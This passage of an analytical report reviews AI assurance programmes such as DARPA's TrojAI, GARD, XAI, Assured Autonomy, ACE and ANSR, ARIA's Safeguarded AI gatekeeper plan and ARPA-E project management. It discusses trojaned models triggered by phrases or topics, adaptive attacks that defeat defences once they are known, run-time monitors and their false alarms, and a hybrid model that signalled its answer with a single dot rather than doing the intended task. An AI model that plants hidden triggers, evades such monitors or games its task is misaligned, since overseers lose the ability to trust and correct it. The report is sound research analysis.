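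Reese and colleagues conclude that TrojAI achieved its core objectives, but that nobody can yet be certain of removing a trojan completely. They call large language models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them. The perfect scores don't contradict this, because the trojans in that round were triggered by fixed phrases, whereas newer attacks can be triggered by a topic or the course of a conversation. Contractors, evaluators and officials wrote the report together, so it isn't an independent verdict on the programme, though they are frank about the failures.

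### GARD and manipulated inputs

GARD was a 48-month DARPA programme that invited bids in February 2019. It dealt with attackers who manipulate a model's inputs or training data rather than the model itself. In its launch statement, DARPA (2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences mostly protected against specific attacks their designers knew about, and attackers soon found ways around them. DARPA wanted defences against broad classes of attack and a theory of why models are vulnerable.

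The programme had one technical area for theory and defences and another for evaluation, and no organisation could win work in both. Every defence team had to protect software that interprets still images, plus audio, video or both. The evaluator was to build scenarios that varied what the attacker knew. In a "white box" attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal numbers. In a "black box" attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. In a "blind" attack, the attacker can't do either and must use an attack developed on another model, which may not work on this one.

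A defence may only work while it is secret. Suppose a drone blurs every image slightly before its network checks for vehicles. An attacker who doesn't know this may design a pattern that the blur destroys, and the defence will get an excellent score. Once the attacker finds out, they can design a pattern that survives blurring. A good result in a white-box test, where the attacker knows how the defence works, is therefore much stronger evidence than a good result in a blind one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) showed how easily evaluations can miss this by tailoring attacks to the weaknesses of each of thirteen published defences.

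In its GARD programme, DARPA relied entirely on published attacks, including any that appeared during the programme, and told the teams not to develop new ones to advance their research. This avoided paying people to invent better ways to fool AI systems, and it gave every team the same attacks to defend against. But on a strict reading, a team could not design an attack specifically against its own defence, even though such an attack is often the most informative test.

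GARD's clearest product is its testing equipment. DARPA (2021) released a virtual testbed called Armory, which runs defences against known attacks and lets researchers change the scenario to see whether a result holds up. Bruce Draper, then speaking for the programme, said that trust often comes from knowing that a skilled evaluator has tested a system with the right tools and data. That is a more modest aim than the "guaranteeing" in GARD's name. DARPA passed some of the programme's defensive tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). GARD appears to have no public final report comparable to TrojAI's, so it is hard to say how much the defences improved.

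### AIQ and guarantees about capability

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified programme (AIQ) aims to provide more than test scores. DARPA compares current AI tests to quizzes for people, and notes that a model may answer differently when someone rewords a question. AIQ's hypothesis is that researchers can use mathematics and better measurement to guarantee what a model can do and to explain when and why it will fail. The programme studies capability, but a guarantee about how a model will handle questions it hasn't been tested on is also a form of assurance.

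DARPA's solicitation *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) criticised current tests for having no proper theory behind them. One of its examples was the apparently sudden appearance of new abilities as models grow, which it attributed to poor scoring. If a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves 0.6% of the problems, while one that manages 90% solves 35%. The score rises sharply even when accuracy on each step improves gradually. DARPA also cited evidence that larger models are more prone to leaking their training data, so better test scores need not mean safer behaviour.

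AIQ asks three questions, each broader than the one before:

- **Specific problems:** given a model's results on some problems, how will it do on similar ones?
- **Classes of problems:** how will it do across a whole kind of task, such as logical reasoning, or a combination of several?
- **Architectures:** which design of model suits a given class of problems, and can researchers tell before training it?

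DARPA suggested Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a model's output can change as its input changes, as one tool. Suppose a model's score on a question can change by at most 2 for each unit of distance between questions. If it scores 0.9 on one question, it must score at least 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 on any question within a distance of 0.1. This turns one test into a guarantee about many questions. But for large networks, the provable limit may be so loose that the guarantee is almost useless. Somebody also has to define the distance between two questions, which is difficult because adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence's text but may reverse its meaning.

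One set of teams develops the mathematics and another tests it on a range of models, and no organisation can do both. The tests use open models such as Meta's language model Llama and at least one other, which may handle images. For specific problems, the teams have to predict test results to within 5% of the true value. They might hide some questions from an existing test, predict the model's score on them and then check the prediction. When comparing architectures, they have to predict which model will do best on a class of problems.

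The 5% target suits capability better than assurance. If a team predicts that a model will be right 99% of the time and it is right 95% of the time, the prediction is within 5%, but the model makes five times as many errors as predicted. Hiding questions from an existing test also leaves the test conditions mostly unchanged, so a prediction that is accurate on those questions may not hold when a soldier asks about something else. Later research on whether evaluations predict a model's behaviour in use has the same problem.

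It is too early to say whether AIQ's hypothesis is right. DARPA planned two 18-month phases and told bidders to assume a start in January 2025, but SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) dates SRI's award to 15 May of that year. If SRI started then, its first phase runs until about November 2026. *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* describes the work of another participant, the software company Kitware, which is building tools that generate new and difficult test questions, including some well outside a model's usual subjects. Kitware planned to present the tools at a workshop in December 2025. They could expose failures that a fixed test would miss, but they would still produce only test scores.

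## Does assurance cost performance?

Assurance can lower a system's performance, narrow the conditions in which it may operate, or take time and money. For example, the survey drone's engineers might choose a simpler vehicle detector because they can analyse it, even though it finds 80% of the vehicles instead of 90%. Its commander might allow flights only by day and in light wind, because the evidence covers only those conditions. Or the team might spend a year on proofs instead of improving the camera software.

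The drawbacks of assurance are easy to confuse because a team can avoid one by accepting another. In daylight, the simple detector may be as accurate as the complicated one, so a team that flies only by day can truthfully report that assurance did not reduce accuracy. DARPA has funded research on these questions since 2017, but most published results cover only one of the drawbacks.

### Explainable AI and the assumed trade-off

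DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021, started from the belief that the most accurate AI is often the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha graphed this in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, with deep learning (neural networks with many layers) at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the other. They called the graph notional, so it showed DARPA's expectation rather than measurements. That expectation is plausible. A decision tree that asks five yes-or-no questions about each picture is easy to follow, but it can sort pictures into at most 32 groups, while a network can combine thousands of features. The tree loses no accuracy, though, on tasks where five questions are enough.

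DARPA sorted the methods it funded into three strategies. One was to modify deep networks so that they learn features people can name, or produce an explanation along with each answer. Another was to use models with a readable structure, such as lists of rules with probabilities. The last was to leave the original model alone and build a simpler one that imitates it. Imitation doesn't reduce accuracy, because the original model still produces the answers, but the explanation may be wrong. If the simpler model agrees with the original in 95% of cases, its explanation is misleading in at least one case in 20, and those may well be the unusual cases that people want explained.

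Eleven teams developed these systems, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. In the planned experiments, people would use each system for a task, such as deciding which of its recommendations an intelligence analyst should pass on. They would do so under four conditions:

- with full explanations
- with partial explanations
- with the explanations switched off
- with a state-of-the-art system that could not explain itself, as a control

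This design separates the performance lost by using an explainable model from the performance gained by showing its explanations. Suppose analysts make 80% of decisions correctly with the control system, 76% with the explainable system when its explanations are off, and 84% when they are on. Switching to the explainable model lowers the analysts' accuracy by four percentage points, and turning on the explanations raises it by eight. An evaluator who tested only the software's accuracy would see the loss but not the improvement in analysts' decisions.

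Gunning and Aha argued that only experiments with people can measure how well an explanation works. CLARA is less strict, and its developers mostly don't have to test their proofs on people. The evaluation framework covered users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance and whether they trusted it appropriately. Satisfaction is the weakest of these measures, because a fluent explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong answer. The format of an explanation also matters. Researchers compared four combinations of explanations and found that some had strengths but none was clearly best, so a result from one interface may not carry over to another.

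The framework did not separately measure the time people spend reading explanations. If each explanation takes 20 seconds, an analyst with 300 recommendations needs 100 minutes to read them all. XAI was therefore well designed to measure lost performance, but less so to measure lost time. In the first phase, the teams also chose their own test problems, which makes it hard to estimate from their results how much is generally lost by making a system explainable.

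### Proofs, monitors and fallbacks on three vehicles

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, also from 2017, dealt with vehicles with learned components. It aimed for "continual assurance", which DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines as provisional evidence at the design stage that engineers keep checking and updating while the vehicle operates. Older safety standards assume that a system stops learning once it is in service.

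DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes tests from the first 18-month phase. Teams working with Boeing used an airfield to test a small aircraft that taxied using learned software. When their monitor detected an obstacle, the aircraft went around it. When something obscured the camera, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue.

HRL Laboratories tested a Polaris MRZR, a military off-road vehicle. Its learned software used laser distance readings to tell the ground from obstacles. The researchers proved properties of a mathematical model of the learned components, and a monitor measured how far the real system departed from that model. Teams from Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspected seabed structures without a map of the area.

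DARPA reported that the land vehicle's verified software performed significantly better than a baseline, and that the undersea vehicle used less time and energy and did the work of several missions in one. These results are only weak evidence against a trade-off, because DARPA gave no figures and compared the undersea vehicle with an older method in which people wrote detailed instructions for each step. Much of the gain probably came from the learned component rather than the assurance tools. To measure the tools' effect on performance, the teams would have had to run the same learned component with and without them.

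Collins Aerospace came closer to this comparison on Boeing's taxiing system. Its team simulated a defect in a learned component and showed the monitor intervening to keep the aircraft safe. This demonstrates the benefit of a monitor when the component is faulty, but a monitor reduces performance when it intervenes while the component is working properly.

After the first phase, programme manager Sandeep Neema said the remaining work included better responses to trouble. When DARPA launched ANSR two years later, it still counted missions lost to frequent fallbacks as a weakness of this approach.

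### How false alarms add up

A monitor with a low false alarm rate per check can still interrupt most missions. Suppose it checks the survey drone 100 times per mission, and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of a mission without a false alarm is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, so false alarms interrupt about 63% of missions.

The table also includes real dangers. Without a monitor, the drone crashes on 2% of missions and completes the rest. The monitor catches 90% of these dangers in time, and any alarm ends the mission.

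| False-alarm rate per check | Missions with a false alarm | Missions completed | Missions ending in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 98% | 2% |
| 1% | 63% | 36% | At most 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 89% | At most 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 97% | At most 0.2% |

All three monitors prevent at least 90% of the crashes, so they might get similar ratings in a safety report, but a commander who needs a map by noon would see a large difference between them.

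Engineers can reduce false alarms by having the drone react only after two alarms in a row. In a 20-minute mission with 100 checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, this cuts the share of missions interrupted by false alarms from 63% to about 1% if errors are independent. But the drone reacts one check, or 12 seconds, later, and at 8 m/s it travels another 96 metres in that time. Checking more often shortens the delay but makes errors less independent, because whatever caused one false alarm is probably still there at the next check. If low sun dazzles the camera for ten checks at a time, and the average false alarm rate is still 1%, false alarms interrupt only about 10% of missions because they come in bursts, but requiring two in a row barely reduces that figure.

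The loss in performance also depends on what the vehicle does after an alarm. If the drone hovers for 30 seconds and then carries on, an average of one false alarm per mission takes up 2.5% of a 20-minute flight. Boeing's taxiing aircraft could similarly stop. A fighter jet cannot stop in flight, so it needs a different fallback manoeuvre, and making that manoeuvre unnecessarily could lose a fight.

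### Blending commands in an F-16

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a less disruptive kind of run-time assurance on the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified for experiments. The system, Guardrails, gradually mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight, instead of switching abruptly between them.

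Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began the backup manoeuvre immediately. Let *x*<sub>θ</sub> be the predicted state of the aircraft θ seconds into the manoeuvre, which lasts up to *T* seconds. A function *h* is positive when the aircraft is within its limits, and another, *h*<sub>b</sub>, is positive when it has reached a condition that the backup controller can maintain indefinitely. The safety margin is the smallest of these values:

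*m* = min{ *h*<sub>b</sub>(*x*<sub>T</sub>), the lowest *h*(*x*<sub>θ</sub>) for θ from 0 to *T* }

If *m* is zero or more, the aircraft still has a safe way out. Guardrails then sets a number λ between 0 and 1 according to how close the aircraft is to losing that way out, and sends the aircraft this command:

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

For example, suppose an aircraft is diving towards an altitude limit of 3,000 metres, and pulling up now would bottom out at 3,050 metres, leaving a margin of 50 metres. If engineers have set λ to rise linearly from 0 at a margin of 200 metres to 1 at no margin, λ is now 0.75. The pilot's command would produce 0 g and the backup manoeuvre 4 g, so the aircraft pulls 3 g. With a margin above 200 metres, the pilot would have noticed no interference.

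In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot flew the aircraft under limits on g-force, altitude and position, and in some tests deliberately tried to break those limits. Guardrails kept the aircraft within the limits every time. Fourteen successes alone can rule out only a failure rate above about 19%, so most of the assurance comes from the mathematics, and the flights are mainly a check that the model fits the aircraft.

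The main benefit of blending is that the pilot can fly closer to a limit. A conservative fallback has to take over well before that point, which puts part of the aircraft's range out of use. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related method to a simulated X-62A flown by a neural network. It argued that filtering the network's commands can perform better than using a conservative backup controller directly. But in the live flights the system supervised a human pilot, and both methods need limits that engineers can express as numbers, such as an altitude.

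### Clearing an AI to fly

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) put AI in control of the same aircraft. Four companies flew their algorithms on it over a 17-hour period in December 2022, according to Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*. Aircraft had long used other kinds of autonomy, but Edwards Air Force Base says machine learning had historically been off limits because of high risk and the lack of independent control.

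ACE put safety pilots on board who could disconnect the AI independently, which made it possible to fly a neural network without first proving how it would behave. The pilots were in effect a human version of run-time assurance, serving as both monitor and fallback. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that engineers also wrote safety rules into the AI pilot's software and sometimes revised the flight software within a day.

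The usual drawback of this approach is narrower operating conditions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a different flight test, shows how engineers impose these limits. A neural network was to fly one aircraft in formation with another. The engineers planned to set a minimum altitude to prevent collisions with the ground, exclude adversaries and simulate every scenario before the flight. Each restriction removed a hazard they would otherwise have had to analyse, but also prevented them from learning how the network would handle it.

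In a harder test in September 2023, ACE's AI flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) described this as the first such test in the air. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reported that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart, which would leave a safety pilot almost no time to step in. The rules in the software must therefore have provided much of the protection.

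The safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. This is good evidence that an AI can fly violent manoeuvres near another aircraft under test conditions. It is weaker evidence about any one version of the software, because engineers changed more than 100,000 lines over 21 test flights, often retraining the AI overnight.

ACE's published results do not show how much the safety rules reduce performance. Engineers could measure this by having the same AI fight in a simulator with and without the rules and comparing how often it wins. If it wins 70% of fights without the rules and 65% with them, following them lowers its win rate by five percentage points. Some of the extra wins without the rules might come from manoeuvres that no air force would allow, such as passing 100 feet from the opponent, so the true loss from reasonable rules could be smaller.

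*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes other drawbacks. Testing on the X-62A does not include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat. The paper also describes the aircraft as too slow and expensive a test bed for the Air Force's plan to buy more than 1,000 combat drones. But one team needed only six months to train a new type of network for live flight, and DARPA said in 2023 that the X-62A let engineers learn and revise much faster than other aircraft would have. So the safety arrangements were expensive, but they probably saved time compared with trying to prove the software safe first. A follow-on programme, AIR, is intended to study several AI aircraft fighting together with incomplete information.

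ACE also studied pilots' trust, because a pilot who has to watch the AI constantly can't concentrate on the wider battle. Defence Connect reported that the Air Force Test Pilot School held a "Trust Capstone" event in simulators and planned further flights to measure trust. There appear to be no public results from either, so it is unclear whether the successful flights made pilots more willing to rely on the AI, or whether their trust matched its reliability.

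### Hybrid systems against learned ones

ANSR was a bet that hybrid AI could improve both performance and assurance. *NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024), an ANSR-funded project at Monash University, provides the most detailed test of the performance claim. A simulated drone had five minutes to find particular cars, such as a red SUV, in a neighbourhood 500 metres square while staying out of forbidden zones. Some scenarios took place at night or in snow or fog.

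NEUSIS uses neural networks to recognise cars and a language model to write short programs that combine the networks' results. An explicit "world model" records where each car probably is and rejects impossible sightings, such as a car inside a wall. A symbolic planner uses the world model to decide where to search next. Cai and colleagues compared NEUSIS with a system made of two existing components, a learned car detector and a standard route planner. They also tested versions that combined parts of both systems. They measured each system's success rate, which is the share of target cars it located to within five metres.

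| Planner | Perception | World model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | No | 29.6% |
| NEUSIS | Standard | No | 31.7% |
| Standard | NEUSIS | No | 36.2% |
| Standard | NEUSIS | Yes | 36.3% |
| NEUSIS | NEUSIS | No | 40.3% |
| NEUSIS | NEUSIS | Yes | 61.8% |

The full system found about twice as many cars as the standard one. The world model added almost nothing with the standard planner but more than 21 points with the NEUSIS planner, probably because only that planner could use what the world model had recorded. This result supports ANSR's idea that learning and reasoning work best when engineers combine them closely.

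However, the standard planner is also symbolic, so the comparison does not test hybrid AI against purely learned AI. Some of the gain also came from ordinary engineering. In a separate series of tests, Cai and colleagues added improvements to the perception software one at a time and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of targets found. The score rose from 5.4 out of 100 to 52.1. The largest step, from 5.4 to 25.3, came from a better way of calculating a car's position from depth measurements. Training the software to recognise colours and types of car added 10.5 points, and the world model added 8.

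The drone also started with an exact map of walls, trees and roads, and such a map might not exist for a foreign city after a month of bombing. Even with this advantage, about 40% of the sightings in its final reports were wrong. We can learn a lot from these results about capability in a simulator, but rather little about assurance. The results are also two years old, and learned vision software has improved a lot since then.

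In 2025, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, working outside ANSR, made a more direct comparison. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* compares fully neural and hybrid systems that were built around the same kind of neural network but reached their final answers differently. On the number tasks, for example, the neural system learned to add from examples, while the hybrid had addition built in as a rule. The last two columns show how much of each system's accuracy an attacker could remove by slightly altering the inputs. Ranges cover different settings of the hybrid.

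| Task | Accuracy, neural | Accuracy, hybrid | Accuracy lost to attack, neural | Accuracy lost to attack, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three handwritten digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18% | 7% |
| Adding five handwritten digits | 28.3% | 96.3–96.8% | 99% | 10–11% |
| Recognising animals and vehicles | 77.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 97% | 94–97% |
| Identifying leaves | 86.3% | 80.9–85.0% | 60% | 68–79% |
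| Tracing a path between dots | 72.6% | 72.7–73.4% | 71% | 97–99% |
| Recognising spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8–87.7% | 66% | 81–87% |

The hybrid's greatest success was in adding five digits. Only one of the 100,000 possible five-digit sequences adds up to zero, so the neural system had very few examples of some totals to learn from, whereas the hybrid had addition built in. The hybrid also needed much less data. With 5% of the training examples for the three-digit task, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 18% for the neural system.

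The hybrid was about six points less accurate on pictures of animals and vehicles. It had to identify features such as "has wheels" and work out the answer from those. Planes do have wheels, but that rule is little help when a photograph shows a plane flying with its wheels up. On leaves, dots and speech, the hybrid was about as accurate or slightly worse, and an attacker could damage it more easily.

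The dots task shows why accuracy and assurance need separate tests. The hybrid was supposed to find the dots and then trace the line between them. Its intermediate results showed that, instead of tracing the line, it switched a single dot on and off to signal its answer. The researchers could discover this fault because part of the system was readable, which is an advantage over the neural network. But adding rules had not prevented the fault, and the hybrid lost almost all its accuracy under attack.

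Research on drones that reason with explicit rules has continued. *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (2026) describes a simulated drone that uses a logic programming language to navigate, search and adapt to new constraints. The paper claims advantages over deep learning in drone control and reports how fast the system reasons in different missions. Hybrid systems need to reason quickly, but these measurements don't show whether a learned controller would have completed more missions. The Johns Hopkins laboratory that evaluates ANSR appears to have published no comparison of the programme's teams.

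### Does hybrid AI remove the trade-off?

Assurance need not reduce performance when people know a correct rule and the system can apply it. Addition is the clearest example. No opaque method can add more accurately than the rule does, so making that step readable doesn't reduce accuracy. Parts of the survey drone's work are similar, such as using the laws of motion to follow a truck that passes behind a warehouse. This is harder to argue for recognising a truck under a tarpaulin, because nobody can write adequate rules for that.

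A hybrid that beats existing systems may still perform worse than it would have without assurance. Suppose the best learned drone finds 80% of vehicles, or 70% if engineers simplify it enough to analyse. A new hybrid finds 85% and is simple enough to analyse, but it would find 90% if its developers used the same maps and rules without keeping it analysable. The hybrid therefore outperforms the best learned drone by five percentage points while providing assurance, but falls five points short of what it could have achieved without it. That loss is half the ten points the learned drone gives up to become analysable, which is a good result, but the trade-off still exists.

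This hybrid would satisfy CLARA's requirement that verification not raise the error rate above the baseline, because that requirement uses the first comparison. The first comparison is suitable for deciding whether the hybrid is an improvement, but a funder needs the second to know how much assurance reduces performance.

Both comparisons leave out the labour of writing the rules. If experts need six months to describe a city's traffic, bridges and building codes, the hybrid should be compared with a learned system whose developers spent six months collecting more data. Hybrids can also be slow to run, which can make them harder to test thoroughly. In the dots task, the Pacific Northwest researchers limited each attack to 10 steps, compared with 100 or 200 in their other image attacks, partly because the hybrid took so long to evaluate. The hybrid did badly even against the shorter attack,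 so the result was clear. If it had done well, they could not have known whether it was robust or the attack was too weak.

ANSR could answer more of the question of whether assurance costs performance with the simulator its teams already use. The evaluator could assign one team a hybrid design and another a purely learned one, with the same maps, sensors, computing power and months of work. It could then measure how many vehicles each drone finds, the share of the mission region where each has adequate evidence of safety, and how often each abandons its mission. The team with the purely learned design should be free to use a current commercial vision model, since that is what the army could otherwise buy.

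## When do agencies continue, redirect or stop a programme?

Agencies that back risky research expect many projects to fail, so they need to notice failure early and spend the money on something better. Milestones help show whether a team is making progress, but they are less useful for deciding whether the work is still worth doing, because that can change while every team is on schedule. In 2025 ARIA dropped an £18 million award from its Safeguarded AI programme before choosing a team, because it expected commercial AI to supply much of what the money would have bought.

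### Ending projects early at ARPA-E

Some of the few data on how such agencies manage projects come from ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy agency modelled on DARPA. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, in *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020), used ARPA-E's internal records to study how it handles risk after making an award. Teams agree technical milestones with a programme director, who reviews their progress every quarter and can change the milestones, the budget or the end date. The director can also end a project early, but more often responds to trouble by adjusting the plan.

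ARPA-E's power to stop projects is valuable because the way it selects them brings in more unusual ideas, and probably more that fail. Goldstein and Kearney found that its directors favoured proposals on which expert reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic.

Suppose an agency has $30 million. Each project costs $1 million for its first year and another $2 million to finish, and one in ten would succeed if finished. If the agency funds ten projects to the end, it can expect one success. For the same $30 million, it could start 20 projects, review them after a year and finish only the five that look best. On average, two of the 20 would succeed if finished. A perfect review would keep both, while a random choice would keep a quarter of them, for an average of half a success. Stopping projects early therefore raises the expected number of successes only if the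 review keeps more than half of the projects that would succeed.

Judging progress may be harder for assurance research than for energy research. A battery team can report its cost per kilowatt-hour after a year. A team one year into a safety proof may be a month from finishing or may be trying to prove something false, and a reviewer can't easily tell which. Intermediate results help, such as a proof for a simpler drone, but somebody has to plan them from the start.

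The ARPA-E records also can't show whether active management causes success, because directors choose which projects to change and may give extra time to teams that would have done well anyway. The early measures of success are imperfect too. Another study by Goldstein and colleagues compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with similar firms. The funded start-ups were more inventive, as measured by patents, but did not do better as businesses than other clean-technology start-ups.

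In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney identified the main features of the ARPA model as a flexible organisation and programme directors with wide authority to design programmes and to select and manage projects. They argued that the model works best for research with a definite mission, on a technology that is immature but could improve quickly, in a field where ordinary markets and institutions fail to develop good ideas. It suits a mature technology less well, because companies can usually make the remaining improvements themselves.

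By that standard, proofs about learned systems are a good candidate because the methods are immature. General AI capability was also one in the 1980s, but companies now fund it themselves. This extends the argument beyond its evidence, since neither Goldstein and Kearney's study nor the paper with Azoulay examined AI assurance. The two also share authors and draw on ARPA-E, so they aren't independent support for each other.

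### Demonstrations in Strategic Computing

Reviews may favour work that looks good in a demonstration. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion on machine intelligence between 1983 and 1993, is a useful test of this. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman recount its history in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA planned the programme as a pyramid, with chips and faster computers at the bottom, AI functions such as vision and speech recognition in the middle, and military applications at the top. The applications included a driverless land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. DARPA hoped that the needs of these applications would guide the research in the lower layers.

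The land vehicle had a schedule of public demonstrations. In the first, in 1985, it followed about a kilometre of road at roughly 3 km/h. Its contractor, Martin Marietta, then had to prepare for a faster and harder run. According to Roland and Shiman, the pressure to be ready for each demonstration competed with the vehicle's other purpose, testing new vision research from universities. The deadlines gave engineers good reason to tune the software to the test road, where even changing shadows could confuse the software.

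This supports the worry about what contractors do. A run at 10 km/h is easy to film and compare with last year's. Measuring how often the vehicle would leave an unfamiliar road would have required many dull runs in different places, and the results might have made the project look worse.

The history offers less evidence that a good demonstration protects a project. DARPA wound down the land vehicle in the late 1980s even though it had become faster. The vehicle's test results counted for less than the judgement of a new manager, Jacob Schwartz, who was sceptical of AI as a whole. He took over DARPA's computing office in 1987 and cut AI funding heavily, while parallel computing, which offered clear gains in speed, became more prominent.

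Strategic Computing was not an assurance programme, and the computers of the time were probably too slow for its aims, however DARPA reviewed it. But a programme like ANSR, which ends in a live exercise, faces the same temptation. A reviewer can reduce that temptation by requiring the assurance results on the day of the flight and not counting the flight as complete without them.

### The original gatekeeper

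ARIA published its first thesis for Safeguarded AI in early 2024, when David Dalrymple was programme director. He wanted to show that society could benefit from very capable AI without giving it direct control of anything important. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's call for proposals from April that year, describes the plan in most detail.

Suppose a grid operator wants AI to balance supply and demand. Engineers, with help from weaker AI assistants, first write a mathematical model of the grid (a "world-model") and a specification of what counts as safe. A more powerful AI, too risky to deploy directly, works inside a secure "box". It produces a controller for the grid and a proof that the controller meets the specification. A "gatekeeper" checks this evidence, and the operator uses only controllers that pass. If the proof stops applying during operation, a more cautious backup controller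 takes over.

Because the world is uncertain, the proof would usually establish an upper limit on the chance of harm. Suppose the specification allows at most a 0.1% chance of a blackout per day. The gatekeeper accepts a controller with a proven limit of 0.08%, but rejects one whose true risk is only 0.02% if the lowest limit that can be proven is 0.3%. Better proof methods therefore make the system more useful as well as safer, because the gatekeeper rejects fewer good controllers.

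ARIA had an economic and a political goal for the programme. It wanted AI to be used in grids, hospitals and supply chains where people don't yet trust it. It also hoped a working example might persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers.

The programme had £59 million and three technical areas. The figures for planned funding come from ARIA's calls and from *ARIA*, a notice for bidders by Innovate UK Business Connect.

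| Original area | Job | Planned funding | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaffolding | Build the language, software and interfaces for models, specifications and proofs | £14.2m for software and interfaces, plus theory and social research | Expanded and renamed Tooling |
| 2. Machine learning | Adapt leading AI models to write world-models, reason about them, find proofs and train controllers | Up to £1m for planning, then £18m | Cancelled |
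| 3. Applications | Try the approach in areas such as energy, transport and health | £5.4m, then £8.4m | First phase continued, second dropped; new calls are for cybersecurity |

ARIA built some decision points into this plan. The software and interface teams faced a "go/no-go" decision after 12 months, and a midpoint review in July 2026 was to narrow the applications to between two and four. For the machine-learning area, ARIA first paid a few small teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and warned them that it might fund none of the proposals.

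### Stopping the £18 million award

ARIA's machine-learning award funded capability mostly in order to produce assurance. Three of its four objectives were to build world-models, reason about them consistently and verify safety. The fourth was to train controllers that performed well and came with guarantees.

ARIA also wanted an unusual institution to hold that capability. Its *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the June call, offered the whole £18 million to one British non-profit with excellent cybersecurity and a board whose sole mission was to serve society at large. Companies and universities could set up a separate non-profit to apply, but could not host the work themselves, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards. Applicants needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. Their proposals could include up to 40 pages on organisation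 and 10 on technical plans.

Applications were due on 1 October 2025. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple dated 28 November, gives ARIA's account of what happened. Close to the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked why they didn't stop at once. Dalrymple had not considered that, but he quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive. They had not yet fully worked out what to do instead.

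Dalrymple's reason was that each of the previous year's leading AI models had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had also exceeded his expectations. He thought many of the abilities the award was meant to develop would soon appear in commercial models anyway.

Suppose, for example, that commercial models can solve 30% of a set of proof problems when the award starts, and the funded team would reach 70% by the end of 2027. If ordinary progress would take commercial models to 40% by then, the award adds 30 percentage points, at £0.6 million per point. If ordinary progress would take them to 65%, the award adds only five points, at £3.6 million per point, even though the team's work is equally good. The same moving-baseline problem affects hybrid AI milestones, but here ARIA acted on it before spending the money.

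In both calls, ARIA asked applicants to measure what existing tools could do and to predict how their results would improve, allowing for general progress in AI. Answers from several expert teams would have been a useful check on Dalrymple's forecast, but ARIA has not published a comparison. It also did not set a public threshold in advance for cancelling the award, such as a score on a proof test. Outsiders can read the argument for stopping but cannot judge how strong the competing bids were.

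Later evidence has mostly favoured the forecast. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published two months after the interview, METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Those tasks are mainly in software, though, and a model that is good at software may not be good at proofs.

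ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, cites more direct evidence from a test with 12,504 formal specifications. Commercial models had to write a program for each specification and prove that the program met it. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. They did this without special training funded by ARIA, which supports the agency's decision not to pay for proof-finding. But the models were given the specifications, whereas a team working on a power grid has to write its own, so the test provides little evidence about whether companies will supply good world-models.

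ARIA also had options between awarding £18 million and awarding nothing. It could have made a smaller award for the parts that companies were least likely to develop, or delayed its choice for six months. A smaller award would have kept a specialist team inside the programme. A delay, however, could have left a new non-profit with barely a year of research, because it would have needed months to hire staff and secure offices, and the whole programme was due to end in December 2027.

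Cancelling at that stage also harmed applicants, who had written long proposals, recruited staff conditionally and asked outside donors for millions of pounds. ARIA saved money, but strong teams may be warier of applying next time if a funder can cancel that late.

### Giving up on agreement about gatekeepers

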